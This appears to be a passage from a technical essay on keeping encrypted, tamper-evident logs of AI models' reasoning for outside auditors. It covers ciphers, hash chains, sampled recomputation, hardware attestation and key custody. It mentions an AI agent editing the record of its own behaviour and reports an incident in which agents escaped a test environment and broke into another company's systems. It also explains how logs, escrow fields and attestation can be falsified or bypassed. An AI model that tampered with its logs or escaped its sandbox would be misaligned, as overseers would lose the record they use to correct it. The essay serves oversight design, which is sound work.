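The server could hide the intermediate states and publish only the last one, in effect making the whole log one long entry. To open any entry, the auditor would then have to work out the state at its start. An auditor who shared that state with a colleague would also reveal every later entry in the chain.

Drawing a fresh seed for each entry solves this, as long as the seeds differ. Two entries of the same length with the same seed have the same final state, so a thief can spot the repetition by comparing the stored numbers and then cancel the mask. If the lengths differ, the thief can read part of the longer text directly. For example, the final state of a four-bit entry is the generator's fifth state, which also supplies the fifth masking bit of an eight-bit entry with the same seed. By repeatedly squaring that state, the thief can recover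 the last four bits of the longer text.

Repeated seeds usually come from ordinary operations. For example, when an engineer copies a running virtual machine, both copies have random-number generators in the same state. With any cipher, a developer that starts thousands of identical servers at once needs to make sure each one collects fresh randomness before it writes its first log entry.

### The volume of activations

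A reasoning model's text is small. A token of English averages about four characters, or four bytes. Activations need room for one list of numbers per layer, as long as the network is wide:

bytes per token = layers × width × bytes per number.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At two bytes per number, it produces about 4.1 million bytes per token. Later open models tend to be narrower. DeepSeek-V3, from the end of 2024, and Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, both have 61 layers and a width of 7,168, so each produces about 0.87 million bytes per token. These figures leave out the numbers computed inside each layer, which would make the volume several times larger.

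With a 3,072-bit N, each squaring provides 11 masking bits. A core of a current server processor needs very roughly two microseconds for a squaring of that size, which gives these times for a single token:

| What the server encrypts for one token | Bytes | Squarings | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | about 4 | 3 | 6 microseconds |
| One layer of DeepSeek-V3 | 14,336 | about 10,400 | 0.02 seconds |
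| All 61 layers of DeepSeek-V3 | 874,496 | about 636,000 | 1.3 seconds |
| All 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B | 4,128,768 | about 3 million | 6 seconds |

The scheme is therefore fast enough for text. It would encrypt a chain of thought of 20,000 characters in about 0.03 seconds. But the activations behind that text, for some 5,000 tokens of DeepSeek-V3, would fill 4.4 gigabytes and take nearly two hours. Adding processors would not speed this up with a single seed, because each squaring depends on the result of the previous one. To use them, the server would have to split the entry into many pieces, each with its own seed. AES, the standard symmetric cipher, would encrypt the same entry in a second or two on one core, because most server processors have dedicated instructions for it that handle several gigabytes a second.

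A faster cipher does not make the files smaller. A service that produced a billion tokens a day on a model like DeepSeek-V3 would need about 875 terabytes a day to store full activations and four gigabytes to store the text. Developers are more likely to keep all the text, but only the activations from a few layers or a sample of conversations. Keeping one layer in 61 reduces the 4.4 gigabytes to about 72 megabytes, which is manageable but still 3,600 times the size of the text.

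### Factoring, now and later

Weis factored RSA-896 in September 2026, setting the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Anyone can check the result, because *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists both primes. The job ran on up to 2,048 GPUs at low priority, in the gaps between the company's regular work, according to a Japanese summary of Weis's post (technews, 2026, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*). The previous long-standing record, RSA-250, took tens of thousands of machines and about 2,700 core-years (*RSA-250 Factored*, 2020).

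Claude did not speed up the underlying method, the number field sieve. Weis concluded that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with fleets of GPUs, and that 2,048-bit keys are not affected. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit key is about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key, and a 2,048-bit key about as strong as a 107-bit one. Each extra symmetric bit doubles the work, so the larger key is about nine billion times harder to break. A monitoring site, *Is RSA broken?* (2026), extrapolates from the 896-bit record to a factor of 35 billion. By that estimate, if Weis's run took 30 GPU-years, breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion. Both factors are rough, but an attacker could not close a gap of that size by buying hardware.

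A better factoring algorithm could close the gap. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google's AI system Cogentic proved that a deterministic algorithm can factor any whole number within a shorter time bound than the previous best proven result, from 1992. But factoring software had performed at this level for decades without a proof. Recommended RSA key lengths already assumed this, as Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of Ledger, pointed out in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026).

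Quantum computers are a more certain danger to long-lived logs. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) notes that Shor's algorithm already provides a way to factor in polynomial time and lacks only a quantum computer able to run it. *Is RSA broken?* cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than a million imperfect qubits would be enough to break a 2,048-bit key, though it lists 21 as the largest number quantum hardware has factored with the algorithm. A longer key helps little, because the computation Shor's algorithm needs grows only modestly with key length.

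Switching to a new cipher later protects only new entries, because the developer always has a copy of the old ones. Google builds both frontier models and quantum computers, and AI companies have told the US government about undisclosed discoveries that weaken some encryption in current use. The organisations that the encryption is meant to keep out may therefore be among the first able to break a weak cipher, and they would have a good reason to keep the files if the encryption relied on factoring.

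### Hybrid encryption

Hybrid encryption solves most of these problems by using a fast symmetric cipher to encrypt the logs. For each log entry, the server creates a random 32-byte entry key and encrypts the text or activations with it. The server stores the result beside a copy of the entry key that only the key holder can recover, then erases the original entry key.

The symmetric part should be an authenticated cipher, such as AES-GCM, which computes a 16-byte tag from the encrypted data and the entry key. When the auditor's software opens an entry, it recomputes the tag and returns nothing if the result differs from the stored one. The software therefore rejects an entry if a thief has submitted altered ciphertext with a stolen encrypted key, or if someone has flipped a bit in storage. A developer that has kept the entry key can still produce a valid tag for a false text, so a valid tag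 does not prove that the entry is true.

The public-key part is a key encapsulation mechanism, or KEM, which has three procedures. The first generates a public and a private key. The second uses the public key to produce a random entry key and its encrypted form. The third uses the private key to recover the entry key from its encrypted form. *Practical Chosen Ciphertext Secure Encryption from Factoring* states that if both the KEM and the symmetric cipher resist chosen-ciphertext attacks, so does the combined scheme. In the standard test for a KEM, the attacker may submit any encrypted key except the target and receives the recovered key. An auditor who published the keys of opened entries would give attackers no more help than this test allows, so publishing them to prove honest decryption no longer endangers the private key.

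The obvious choice for the KEM is ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST published as a standard in 2024. It relies on equations with small errors added, instead of on primes. In a toy version, all arithmetic is modulo 97 and the private key is 5. The key holder multiplies 10 by 5, adds an error of 1 and publishes the pair (10, 51). They do the same with 71, where 71 × 5 is 64 modulo 97, and publish (71, 65). To send one bit, the server adds the two pairs to get (81, 19). It sends that sum for a 0. For a 1, it first adds 48, about half of 97, to the second number and sends (81, 67). The key holder multiplies 81 by 5, which gives 17 modulo 97, and subtracts that from the second number, which leaves 2 for a 0 or 50 for a 1. The errors keep the result from being exactly 0 or 48, but it is close enough to one of them to show which bit was sent.

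Anyone could find the 5 by trying all 97 possibilities. ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version, has 1,024 unknowns, and the schoolbook method for solving equations fails because combining the equations makes the errors too large. ML-KEM also checks for tampering. The key holder's software repeats the encryption using what it decrypted and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. If they differ, the software returns a meaningless key, and the authenticated cipher then rejects the entry.

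The overall plan is still that of Blum and Goldwasser, with a newer part in each role.

| Task | Blum–Goldwasser | Hybrid encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Short secret, new for each entry | Seed | Entry key |
| Producing the mask | Repeated squaring | AES |
| Letting the key holder recover the secret | Final state, 256 bytes with a 2,048-bit N | Encrypted key, 1,568 bytes with ML-KEM-1024 |
| Trapdoor | Two primes | Solution of the noisy equations |
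| Showing that someone has altered the entry | Nothing | Tag, 16 bytes |

The developer can still encrypt without being able to decrypt, and the key holder can still be offline for years. Each entry grows by about 1,600 bytes, which is noticeable for a one-line refusal but trivial for a long chain of thought. But a developer that saves an entry's key can still read that entry later.

### A repair that keeps factoring

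This design can also keep the squaring generator. In 2009 Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz turned Blum–Goldwasser into a KEM and proved that it resists chosen-ciphertext attacks as long as factoring is hard and a hash function in the scheme is secure. Their paper describes it as the first practical scheme to base this resistance on factoring alone. The generator only has to produce a short key, so the size of the log no longer matters.

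Resisting these attacks required changing the public key as well as the stored data. Earlier work had shown that if a scheme's public key is only a product of primes, no standard proof can show that the scheme both resists these attacks and is as hard to break as factoring. The parity attack above suggests why. A proof that turns every successful attacker into a factoring program can do the same with an auditor who answers the attacker's queries.

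In outline, all arithmetic is modulo N, g is a public quadratic residue and M is a fixed power of 2. The key holder picks a secret exponent α and publishes X = g^(αM). To encrypt, the server picks a random r and computes

R = g^(rM), t = hash(R), S = (gᵗX)ʳ.

The number R corresponds to the old final state, which the server reaches by repeated squaring from a secret seed. The other stored number, S, is the addition. Multiplying it out gives S = g^(rt) · R^α. The key holder knows α, so they can divide by R^α and keep g^(rt). If the pair is honest, raising that to the power M must give Rᵗ. If it doesn't, the key holder refuses to decrypt. (The actual scheme squares some of these numbers to deal with plus and minus signs.)

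An attacker can easily invent an R, but to invent an S that passes the check, they would need either α or the r used to make R, and anyone who knows r already knows the key. Changing R also changes t, so an S copied from a stolen entry would not pass the check. The trick with 81 would fail because the attacker would have to follow the honest procedure to get an answer.

The key holder then combines g^(rt) with R to compute the seed, without taking any square roots. The private key is therefore α, and many key holders could share one N. For logs, this shifts the risk to whoever generated the shared N. They could have kept the primes and used them to take square roots from R and open every entry.

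The repair takes little computation. With a 1,024-bit N and 80-bit keys, Hofheinz and Kiltz count 3,352 multiplications to encrypt and 2,376 to decrypt. Both N and the keys would have to be longer today, but the computation would still be negligible compared with running the model. However, a large enough quantum computer could break their scheme using Shor's algorithm, so it is a poor choice as the only encryption for a log that must stay secret for twenty years.

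### Lattice cryptography at the end of 2026

The noisy equations in ML-KEM belong to lattice cryptography, which cryptographers chose largely because they knew of no fast quantum attack. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that an internal version of Claude found. One gives a quantum algorithm for the kind of problem behind ML-KEM. The algorithm's running time grows much more slowly than anyone had expected as those problems get larger in a certain way. Martin reported that the other three papers support the security of lattice systems.

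CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who had seen the papers in advance, found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks that were already infeasible. Breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. This is because the attack gains its advantage when each component of the system becomes larger, whereas ML-KEM gets stronger by adding components and keeps each one at 256 numbers. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

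The panel expects the quantum attack to improve. The attack exploits the regular structure that makes ML-KEM compact and fast, and Anthropic found no comparable quantum attack on lattices without that structure. The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly. The highest level is an easy choice for a log because ML-KEM-1024 adds only 480 bytes per entry compared with the middle version.

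On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It told organisations to move to those standards faster. Soghoian (2026) observes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this confidence seems to concern only the published lattice work. The statement names no algorithms and does not appear to address the discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately.

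Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, tried to work out what those discoveries are by comparing the algorithms that the US National Security Agency told operators to look for with those it left out. The list includes the common 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, but not RSA. Valsorda infers that those curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that ML-KEM is fine. Soghoian reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one of the curves, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. The inference is plausible, but neither the agencies nor the companies have confirmed it.

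### Combining two schemes

A server can derive each entry key from two key encapsulation mechanisms (KEMs). It runs both, hashes the two secrets together with their encrypted forms, and uses the hash as the entry key. An attacker then has to break both KEMs to recover the key. The second KEM adds code, which can contain mistakes, and gives the key holder a second private key to guard.

Web browsers already do this, usually by pairing ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve called X25519. Valsorda notes that the NSA, which previously opposed such combinations, now permits this one because it is so widely available. Availability matters for web traffic, where millions of machines have to agree on a method, but a developer and its key holder control both ends of the log and can choose freely. X25519 is a weak choice for them because a quantum computer would break it and an ordinary computer may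 soon be able to. RSA with a 3,072-bit key, or Hofheinz and Kiltz's scheme at a similar length, would give better protection if someone found a way to break ML-KEM on ordinary computers. Neither would help against a quantum attack on ML-KEM, since a quantum computer large enough for that could also factor N.

A better partner would resist quantum computers for a different mathematical reason. The scheme Robert McEliece proposed in 1978 relies on the difficulty of correcting errors in a scrambled code. Its modern version, Classic McEliece, has a public key of about a megabyte at its higher security levels, which is awkward for a website that must send one to every visitor. A logging server loads the public key once and uses it for months, and the encrypted key it stores with each entry is only about 200 bytes. In 2025, NIST chose a different code-based scheme, HQC, as its backup for ML-KEM.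 HQC has much smaller public keys but adds many kilobytes to each entry.

ML-KEM-1024 alone is probably enough for ordinary reasoning text that will be harmless in two years. If a log contains users' medical details or a model's full activations, there is a strong case for adding a code-based scheme, because it adds little overhead per entry and the developer can keep the encrypted files indefinitely. Each entry should also record which schemes and keys protect it, so that a developer can switch new entries to a better scheme within days, though moving old ones is harder.

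## Checking that the encrypted log is true and complete

Strong encryption stops people without the key from reading a stored log entry, but it doesn't control what the developer's server does with the text beforehand. The server could encrypt made-up text in place of the real text, skip an entry, or log the real text but save a readable copy elsewhere. In every case, an auditor who inspects the storage sees only bytes that look random.

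Dishonest management is only one possible cause of a false or incomplete log. Logging software may drop entries when a server runs short of capacity, an engineer may switch it off to fix an outage, and an AI agent with access to the right machine could edit the record of its own behaviour. Some remedies detect accidents and intruders but not a company that falsifies its log from the start.

### What "auditor-only" promises

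A promise that only the auditor can read the log could mean that nobody else can read the stored history, that nobody else ever saw the data, or that nobody else can train a model on it. Encryption keeps others from reading the stored history or training on it, provided the server erases the entry keys and the plain text. But the developer has the reasoning before the server encrypts it, so encryption can't prevent the developer from seeing it or training on it then.

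Developers also need this data, because their safety monitors check a model's reasoning for signs that the model is cheating or that a user is planning an attack. They can still do this if the log is encrypted, since a monitor can read the text in memory before the server encrypts it, and can stop the model or alert staff at once. But the developer can't search the encrypted logs later. If its staff discover in June a kind of deception that the monitor missed, they have to ask the auditor to search the spring's logs for earlier cases.

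A developer could reduce this loss by keeping readable text for a limited time, for example thirty days, and then deleting it so that only the encrypted copy remains. Until then, the auditor does not have exclusive access. Someone also has to delete any alerts that quote the reasoning, because they are readable copies too.

### The Clipper chip

In the best-known key escrow system, the Clipper chip, users could give the government useless copies of their keys, because the receiving device had no way to check them. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary telephone calls. As Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, US officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed the Clipper chip as a replacement that let police decrypt calls. The government announced the chip in April 1993, persuaded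 AT&T to use it, and agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices. The government also let companies freely export products containing the chip, which it did not allow for other strong encryption.

At the start of a call, two Clipper devices established an 80-bit session key, and the sending chip transmitted a 128-bit field containing a copy of that key for the government. To make the field, the chip encrypted the session key under its own unit key, which no other chip had. It added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, then encrypted the whole package under a family key that all the chips shared. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had a valid field.

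The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named NIST and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division as the two agencies that would each hold half of every unit key. It noted that one half alone was no help in decrypting a call. Police with a lawful wiretap would decrypt the field with the family key, read the serial number and send it to both agencies with a written request. Combining the two halves with XOR gave the unit key, which decrypted the session key needed to decrypt the call. NIST approved the system as a voluntary standard on the day of the announcement, February 4, 1994, although the vast majority of public comments were negative.

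Many critics asked why anyone should trust the government with the keys. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, asked what stopped people from using the chip's cipher without sending a usable field. The NSA had given him a prototype card that included the chip's functions and agreed that he could publish his results.

The receiving chip had the session key and the family key but not the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the encrypted copy of the session key in the field was genuine. It could test only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed that a sender could try random 128-bit strings on their own card until one passed. Each try took 38 milliseconds, so the search took about 42 minutes on average, or under 45 seconds with 60 cards. The receiving chip would accept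 the string, but police who decrypted it would find a random serial number and a random key. Blaze built a file-encryption program that did this, and apart from the delay it worked like the legitimate version.

If both people were willing to cheat, they did not need to search for a valid field. The receiving device could generate one and feed it to itself, so the sender never had to transmit one. Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* describes how a caller could also send a valid field from someone else's device. Police who decrypted the field would then blame the wrong person, and a guilty person could claim in court that this had happened to them.

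The *New York Times* reported Blaze's finding on its front page. In June 1994, NIST replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the designers had known users could defeat the access feature, and had accepted this because doing so took substantial time and trouble. NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would probably use a different product. Clipper had faded away by the end of the decade. Blaze thinks it would have failed even with a sound mechanism, because the key database was an attractive target and the chip made encryption expensive when it could otherwise be cheap.

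Blaze's suggested repairs included a checksum of 32 or 64 bits. At 38 milliseconds a try, one card would have needed about five years to get past a 32-bit checksum by trial and error. But the receiving chip still could not have examined the escrowed key itself, so an escrow system needs a field that others can check without decrypting it.

An encrypted AI log is more exposed than Clipper was, because it has no receiving chip to reject bad fields. A server could store 1,568 random bytes where the encrypted entry key belongs, and nobody without the private key could distinguish them from real ML-KEM-1024 output. When the entry failed to open years later, the developer could blame a faulty disk.

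A zero-knowledge proof can catch this early by letting the server prove that the stored key unlocks the stored entry without revealing either. Such proofs need far more computation than the encryption. With less computation, the key holder can test a few new entries each day, using software that opens an entry, checks its tag, discards the text and reports only whether it opened. But the private key is easier to steal if it is used regularly instead of locked in a safe. Both methods show only that an entry opens, so its contents could still be false.

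### Linking the entries

To expose missing or altered entries, the server can number every entry and chain them together with a hash function. A hash function turns any file into a short value, typically 32 bytes, and nobody can find a second file with the same value. To make each link in the chain, the server hashes an encrypted entry together with the previous link. It stores the new link beside the entry.

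In a toy version, the encrypted entries are the numbers 2, 14 and 7, and each link is the remainder when (10 × previous link + entry)² is divided by 97. Starting from 0, the links are 4, 6 and 27. If someone changes the 14 to 15, the second link becomes 18 and the third becomes 49. If they delete the 14, the last link becomes 75. An auditor who had written down the 27 would notice either change without being able to read the entries.

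A chain alone is no protection if the developer has the only copy of the log, because the developer can rewrite it and recompute every link. One defence is forward integrity, which means that someone who takes over the logging machine today can't secretly alter what it wrote yesterday. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit 1997 work by Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining this property for logs.

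Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gave a simple construction the following year. The logging machine starts with a secret, A₀, and shares it with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry j, it uses the current secret Aⱼ to compute an authentication code, a kind of keyed checksum, over the latest link. It then computes

Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ)

and erases Aⱼ. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so an intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only A₅₀₁ and can't make a valid code for a revised entry 499. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute all the secrets and check all the codes. It could also forge entries, because it has the same secrets as the logging machine. Holt and Seamons (2005), in *Logcrypt*, used public keys instead, which let one party verify a log without being able to write it.

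Ma and Tsudik found two gaps in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme. An intruder can cut off the end of the log, which is likely to contain the signs of the break-in, and the shorter log may still pass verification. If the verifier checks only the most recent code, the intruder can also alter older entries, because the intruder has the secret needed to make that code. Ma and Tsudik's own scheme combines all the codes into a single running code, which no longer matches if anyone removes or alters an entry.

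These schemes all assume that the machine is honest until an intruder captures it. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover. In an email quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey repeated that such logs work only if the machine is honest when it writes them. With an AI log, the auditor has to assume that the owner may be dishonest from the first entry and could keep A₀. Forward integrity is still useful against hackers, and against an AI agent that gains control of a logging server partway through a task.

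### Publishing the links

A developer can make later changes to the log detectable by publishing the latest link at regular intervals. Each published link is a commitment, a short value that fixes every earlier entry without revealing it. If a model causes harm in March and an investigation begins in June, the developer can no longer alter the March entries undetected. It would have had to falsify them in March, before anyone knew which ones would matter.

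In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built and measured such a system for AI agents. Each record covers one action and includes what the model proposed, who approved it, what ran and what changed. The recorder chains the records and groups them into batches of 100. Within each batch, it hashes the records in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and it lets anyone prove that a record belongs to the batch by showing seven hashes instead of all 100 records. The recorder combines the final hash with the one for the previous batch and publishes the result on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite.

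To test the system, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions. The table gives the share of attempts that each version of the system detected.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
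| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone did not detect changes to the last record, because no later record links back to it. Only publication protected against an operator who shows different histories to different auditors, because each history is consistent on its own.

The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per record, compared with 20 for plain logging, and increased record size from 272 bytes to 512. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 records would cost about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain, or nearly $6,900 on the main Ethereum network. Most of the measurements used synthetic workloads, but the overhead could be many times higher and still be trivial compared with the resources needed to run a model. A blockchain may not be necessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already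 agree on whom to trust. The developer could also send each link to several auditors, who would compare what they received.

The recorder deliberately leaves out the chain of thought. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that reasoning text varies between models and versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that model providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. A developer can still chain its own encrypted reasoning, since a chain needs only a hash of each entry. A more serious limit is that the recorder does not guarantee a complete log. An action that bypasses it leaves no record and no gap in the chain.

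Auditors need evidence from outside the log to find such omissions. With every answer, the server could send the user a receipt containing a hash of the log entry, and the auditor could later demand the entry that matches any receipt. An auditor posing as a customer could collect receipts without the developer knowing which ones. For a company's internal use of its models, the auditor could compare the number of logged tokens with the hours that the company's processors ran. This comparison would not reveal a handful of missing entries, but it would make a large unlogged project hard to hide.

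### Recomputing a sample of entries

A complete, unaltered log can still contain entries that were false when the server wrote them. To find these, the auditor has to decrypt some entries and check them against the model. The auditor can run the recorded prompt and reasoning through the same version of the model and see whether it would plausibly have produced that reasoning from that prompt.

A second run can't be expected to match the first exactly, because processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run. One small difference can change a token, after which the two texts diverge. To get around this, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, forced the second run to choose the same tokens as the first and compared the scores behind each choice. They designed the method for a different problem, catching providers that charge for a large model while running a cheaper one,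 or that bill customers for hidden reasoning tokens the model never produced.

The provider first publishes a hash of its model. While answering a request, the server records the scores it used to choose each token, and it sends the user a hash of those scores with the answer. Some users are secretly auditors, who identify themselves after receiving the answer and demand a proof. The provider then reruns the model at full precision and proves how far the new scores are from the recorded ones, without revealing the model.

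When an honest server ran the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, its probabilities differed from the full-precision ones by more than 0.1 for only 0.017% of tokens. That share rose to 1.7% when the server used less precise arithmetic to save money, and to 11% when it substituted the 8-billion-parameter version. Across several models and sets of questions, the test caught a substituted model in 42% to 99% of single requests, but reduced precision in only 1.3% to 10.3%. Extrapolating from a few thousand requests, Guo and colleagues estimate that the test would wrongly flag fewer than one honest request in 100,000.

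The method slows the server by 1% or less. The largest open models need about 1 kilobyte of stored data per token, which is far more than the text but far less than full activations. At a billion tokens a day, this is about a terabyte daily. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the original answer, which is practical only because auditors request so few. Guo and colleagues describe the method as working without trusted hardware, but their prototype produces its proofs inside a protected area of an Intel processor.

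Recomputation would probably expose reasoning in a safety log that a person or a different model had written, because the real model would assign many of the words a low probability. But it would not expose a developer that ran the real model fifty times on the same prompt and logged the most innocent-looking result. Models use random numbers to choose among likely tokens, so one remedy is to take those numbers from a source the developer doesn't control, such as a public random-number service, so that each prompt has essentially one correct result.

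Recomputation could also reduce the storage problem. An auditor with the logged text and the model's weights can regenerate the activations to within rounding error, so the developer doesn't need to store gigabytes of them. But the developer would have to keep every retired model working, and the auditor would need either the weights or a supervised run on the developer's machines.

### How many entries to check

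If a fraction f of the entries is false and every check recognises a false entry, n random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of entries that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | about 3 million |

The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the log, so 300 are enough to expose a developer that falsifies 1% of a billion entries. They are almost useless against a developer that changes one entry in a million to hide a single incident, which may well be the more important case for safety. Guo and colleagues assume that a cheating provider misbehaves on at least 10% of requests, which is reasonable for a company trying to save money but not for one trying to conceal an accident. An unreliable test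 makes detection even less likely. If each check recognised a false entry only 1.3% of the time, 300 checks of a log with 1% false entries would have about a 4% chance of finding one.

Auditors can improve their chances by concentrating on the entries most likely to matter, such as those from agents that can modify the developer's own code, or those written around the time of a known incident. They should choose entries only after the developer has published the links that cover them, and the developer must not be able to predict the choice. Otherwise it would know which entries it could safely falsify. More checking is not always better, because checking millions of entries would mean opening millions of users' conversations.

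### Logging inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment might show that the developer has kept no readable copy, which chains and random checks can't do. This is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's administrators. It can produce an attestation, a statement of which code it is running, signed with a key that comes from the chip. An auditor who has examined the logging software can compare the attestation with a hash of the approved version.

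*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how Intel's and NVIDIA's versions of confidential computing work together to protect prompts, tokens, activations and model weights in the processor, in the GPU's memory and on the connections between them. A developer could run both the model and the logging software inside this protected area. The software would release an answer only after writing the log entry, then erase the entry key and the plain text. This would give the auditor evidence that the server erases its secrets, which the encrypted entries alone cannot provide. The developer's safety monitors would also have to run inside the protected area and send out only their alerts.

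Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for their recorder. Outsiders could check that the approved software was running, instead of having to trust the operator to keep recording switched on. Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% from this kind of arrangement on NVIDIA's H100 chips, and point out that services running on other hardware, such as Google's own AI chips, would need an expensive redesign.

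Attestation is only reliable if the hardware behind it is secure. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting to properties of large generative models, assumes that the Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU work as described. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment to observe the traffic between its processor and memory. They recovered a secret key that Intel's system uses for attestation, even though the server's security software was fully up to date. They could then sign false attestations, and they passed NVIDIA's check while running AI workloads with no protection.

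The Hacker News (2025) reported the attack in October 2025, weeks after researchers had published two others. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope for their products, and Intel has indicated that a software update can't fix the memory encryption in current processors. Some attacks don't need physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root secret from the first generation of AMD server chips with the current form of this protection. With that secret, they could forge attestations for any version of the chip's internal software, including fully patched ones. They demonstrated the attack only on that generation, and it may not work on later chips.

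Customers who rent protected machines from a large cloud company may accept these risks, because they already trust the company to guard its buildings. An auditor of AI logs can't rely on that, because the developer or its cloud provider controls the building. Chuang and colleagues report that some organisations have begun checking where a machine is, or accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. An auditor could require the developer to use approved machines, kept in a locked room that its staff can't enter alone. This would be expensive for all of a company's machines, but may be practical for those that run its most capable internal models. The auditor would still need to recompute a sample of entries, because an attestation signed with a stolen key passes the same checks as a genuine one.

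## Who should hold the private key

Whoever holds the private key can read the whole log, and cryptography offers no way to tell whether the holder is careful. The choice of holder therefore depends on facts about each institution, such as who funds it, who can give it orders and how long it is likely to exist.

### What the job requires

A key holder has to be independent of the developer, meaning it loses no income, access or favour by opening an entry the developer would rather keep closed. It has to protect the key from outside thieves and its own staff. Courts and governments should find it hard to make the holder open entries for purposes unrelated to auditing. The holder needs enough technical skill to guard the key and run the decryption, but it can leave interpretation to the auditor. It should still exist when someone needs an entry, which may be twenty years from now. If it misuses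 the key, someone must be able to find out and punish it.

No institution does well on all six tests, partly because the tests conflict. For instance, courts can't punish a holder they can't reach. Court orders can be a bigger risk than they seem, because they can cover the key itself and not just a particular record. In 2013 the FBI wanted data about one user of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, and a US court ordered its owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the private key that protected about 400,000 users. Levison surrendered the key and closed the service.

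### The developer

AI providers already encrypt reasoning text, and they hold the keys themselves. When a customer's program calls a reasoning model, the provider often sends back the raw chain of thought as an encrypted block alongside the answer. The program can't read the block but returns it with the next request. The provider then decrypts it, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning even if the provider has stored nothing.

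Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, tested these blocks in May 2026 (*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*). He found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems rejected a block after any change to the encrypted data, but accepted an unchanged block in a different conversation and even from a different account. Green inferred that each company probably uses one global key for all its customers' reasoning. If so, the same rarely changed key also encrypts the reasoning of customers who have asked the company to retain none of their data.

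OpenAI told Green that the report was not reproducible. Green then sent the test scripts, but too late. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications, though it might add a warning to its documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was fine but still advised both companies to stop reasoning blocks from working across sessions and accounts. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) reported recovering hidden reasoning from such blocks. A single key is convenient to run, so anyone who holds the key to a log will also be tempted to use just one.

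There is also a reasonable case for leaving the log key with the developer. The developer already has the text before it is encrypted, so nobody new would gain access to users' data. It has skilled security staff and a commercial reason to prevent leaks. It could also search old entries without asking an outsider to decrypt them.

If the developer holds the key, outsiders see only what the developer chooses to show them. Outside access was limited after a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days in OpenAI's offices, on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could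 redact any non-public information from their report. An outsider who held the key to a log of the agents' reasoning could have gone back to it later to investigate further questions.

### An auditor paid by the developer

The people best able to understand a log entry work for the few organisations that test frontier models. The simplest alternative is to give the key to one of these organisations, because it can then read the logs itself and nobody else has to see the text.

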